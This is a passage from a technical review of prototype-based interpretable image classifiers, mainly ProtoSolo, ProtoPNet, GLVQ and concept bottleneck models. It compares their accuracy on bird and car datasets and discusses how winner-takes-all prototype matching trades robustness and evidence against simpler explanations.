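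*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes that really are typical of their classes. It compares a trained linear classifier with one that uses the average feature vector of each class as its prototype. The prototype classifier was less accurate by 4.7 points for vision models, 6.3 for language models that predict the next word, and 12.1 for language models that read a text in both directions.

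A deep network also weakens GLVQ's guarantee, which then covers changes to the features instead of the image. If the network never stretches distances by more than a factor $L$, a margin of $m$ in the features guarantees a margin of $m/L$ in the image. Khan and colleagues trained their networks towards such a limit, but 25 per cent of the sampled pairs of MNIST images and 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pairs still exceeded it. The training made the networks more resistant to some attacks but did not guarantee their robustness.

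### ProtoSolo

None of these classifiers compares parts of an image, as ProtoPNet does. Peng, He and Chen (2025), in *ProtoSolo*, designed a part-based network in which each class relies on one prototype at a time. Like ProtoPNet, it has ten prototypes per class and the logarithmic similarity. It then passes on only the best match in each class:

$$G_k = \max_{j \in P_k} s_j , \qquad \text{score}_t = \sum_k w_{tk}\, G_k .$$

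Here $P_k$ is the set of class $k$'s prototypes. For 200 bird species, the linear layer receives 200 numbers instead of 2,000. An L1 penalty pushes the weights between different classes towards zero.

ProtoSolo also changes what a prototype is. The backbone produces 64 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, each recording where in the photograph the network detected some pattern. ProtoPNet compares prototypes with all the numbers at one position, while ProtoSolo compares them with one whole grid. Peng and colleagues wanted each comparison to cover the whole photograph because a single comparison determines the prediction. But a prototype can match any of the 64 grids, so a high similarity means that some pattern, possibly a different one, occurs in the same places as the prototype's pattern did in the training image.

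Peng and colleagues count the prototypes needed to explain one class's score, and report these results with a ResNet50 backbone:

| Network | Prototypes, birds | Accuracy, birds | Prototypes, cars | Accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 10 | 79.2% | 10 | 86.1% |
| PIPNet | 12 | 82.0% | 11 | 86.5% |
| ProtoSolo | 1 | 74.9% | 1 | 89.5% |

Of the ten networks they compare, ProtoSolo is the most accurate on cars, but on birds it beats only one of the others and is 10.5 points behind the best. Their claim that it matches the best interpretable methods in accuracy therefore holds for cars but not for birds.

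Their ablations, which change one part of the design at a time, help to explain the difference. *Projection* is the step that replaces each prototype with its nearest match from the training images:

| Version | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, all ten matches | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| ProtoPNet, best match of ten | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| ProtoPNet, one prototype per class | 72.6% | 87.7% |
| ProtoSolo with projection | 74.8% | 89.1% |
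| ProtoSolo without projection | 74.9% | 89.5% |
| ProtoPNet without projection, all ten matches | 79.8% | 89.9% |

Using only the best match lowered ProtoPNet's accuracy by 6.8 points on birds but raised it by 1.3 points on cars. This is the most direct measurement available of how much the other nine matches help, which evidently depends on the images. Choosing the best of ten prototypes was also no more accurate than having only one per class, though the extra prototypes may show people more of a class's variety, as Peng and colleagues argue.

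ProtoSolo's lead on cars depends on projection, as the last row shows. Without projection, ProtoPNet reaches 89.9 per cent, slightly more than ProtoSolo. Projection lowers ProtoPNet's accuracy more because its car prototypes lie at an average distance of 1.16 from their nearest training match, compared with 0.01 for ProtoSolo's. ProtoSolo could therefore keep projection, which makes its prototypes exactly what the explanation shows, for a loss of 0.4 points or less.

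### The weights that remain

In ProtoSolo, each class's score depends on a single prototype, apart from tiny contributions from other classes. The closest prototype overall can still belong to a class that isn't predicted, because each class's highest similarity is multiplied by a learned weight. For example, if class A's highest similarity is 3.0 with a weight of 1.0, and class B's is 2.8 with a weight of 1.2, B outscores A by 3.36 to 3.0.

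Differences of this size occur in the trained network. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a photograph of a Laysan albatross has a similarity of 4.99 to the closest prototype of that species, which gives a score of 15.89. Its similarity to the closest western gull prototype is 1.92, which gives a score of 5.11. Dividing each score by its similarity implies weights of about 3.18 and 2.66, a ratio of 1.2. The albatross would also have won with equal weights. But if another photograph had a similarity of 4.99 to a gull prototype, a similarity of 4.2 to an albatross prototype would be enough to give the albatross the higher score.

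Peng and colleagues report that all the weights between different classes are smaller than 0.005 and that their total size is close to zero, so these weights hardly affect the prediction. For the weight each class gives its own best match, they report only that it is above 1. If the largest of these weights is $\rho$ times the smallest, the class of the closest prototype is certain to be predicted only when that prototype's similarity is more than $\rho$ times that of every other class's best match. They don't give $\rho$ or count how often the weights lead to a different class from that of the closest prototype.

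Fixing the weights would close this gap. If every class has the same positive weight for its own best match and zero for all others, the prediction is

$$\arg\max_k \max_{j\in P_k} s_j ,$$

which is the winner-takes-all rule. ProtoSolo in fact starts from an equivalent of it, because Peng and colleagues use ProtoPNet's initial weights, which favour the class with the largest total similarity. Here each class supplies only its best match, so the closest prototype decides until training makes the weights unequal. Resetting the weights of a finished ProtoSolo and testing it again would show how much accuracy they add.

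### What a single match leaves out

A network that relies on one match is more vulnerable to false matches. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, even a perfect false match with one red-cockaded prototype would add only about 10 points, too few to overcome the red-bellied woodpecker's lead of nearly 16. Under winner-takes-all, any false match with a similarity above 6.5, that of the closest prototype, would change the prediction.

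The risk grows with the number of prototypes. Suppose each wrong-species prototype has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally matching a photograph better than the right species does. With 1,990 such prototypes and independent errors, at least one will do so in 18 per cent of photographs. GLVQ's good results under attack don't remove this risk, because those attacks made small changes to whole images, whereas a backbone can be badly wrong about one patch. In CBC's fish crow example, it took several other components to keep an uninterpretable one from deciding the class.

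Winner-takes-all also discards evidence from other parts of the object. Suppose a photograph of a summer tanager, whose head looks much like a scarlet tanager's, has these similarities:

| Species | Head | Wings | Best match | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tanager | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Summer tanager | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.74 |

The closest prototype is the scarlet tanager's head, so winner-takes-all gets the species wrong, while the sum gets it right because it includes the wings. The clearest match is often a part that related species share, which may be why ProtoPNet needed its other matches for birds. Cars might be easier to tell apart from one view of the body, but Peng and colleagues don't test this.

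A prototype of the whole object avoids the problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) trained a network to detect 312 named attributes in the bird photographs. Each species has one prototype, a list of the attributes it should and shouldn't have, and the network predicts the species whose list is closest to the detected attributes. The distance adds up the mismatches over all 312 attributes, so every visible part is taken into account even though the prediction depends on only the closest prototype.

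This network classified 76.0 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent for logistic regression, a linear classifier with free weights, on the same attributes. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted some of the detected attributes, the network was more robust than logistic regression. They suggest this is because large weights amplify errors. In their network, a wrong attribute can shift a distance by at most 1, since every attribute counts equally. The network's explanations are longer, though, because describing how a photograph resembles its prototype may involve many attributes.

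### Between one match and all of them

*Diverse by Design* (2026) keeps the weighted sum to use this wider evidence. Each of a class's prototypes is compared with a different part of the backbone's output, and the head adds up the similarities using learned weights.

Other designs let the closest prototype decide the class when it is clearly ahead, and let the other prototypes affect the result when it is not. Summing the exponentials $e^{\beta s_j}$ over each class's prototypes does this. With $N$ prototypes per class, the closest prototype's class must win once its lead $\Delta$ is large enough that $\beta\Delta$ exceeds $\ln N$. With $\beta = 10$ and two prototypes per species, a lead of 0.07 is enough. The scarlet tanager's head leads by only 0.01, so the wings can still affect the result, and the summer tanager wins by about 15,100 to 13,400. With $\beta = 20$, the closest prototype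 has more influence, and the scarlet tanager wins again.

Tang and Zhao's skin-lesion classifier is a trained example of this design. Robust soft LVQ is an older one. It treats each prototype as the centre of a Gaussian and scores a class by the total density of its prototypes. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) uses robust soft LVQ alongside versions of GLVQ. Averaging each class's two best matches would also classify the tanager correctly, by 0.87 to 0.58, though no published work seems to compare such an average with a plain maximum.

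The MNIST version of CBC combines the two approaches in another way. It has two sets of weights per digit, each representing one form of the digit. Only the better-matching set counts, but the evidence for each set comes from several components. With as many components as GLVQ had prototypes, CBC was 6.9 points more accurate than GLVQ, though some of that gain may come from counting absent features, which GLVQ can't do. Explaining a prediction requires showing which set of weights matched better and what each component contributed to that match.
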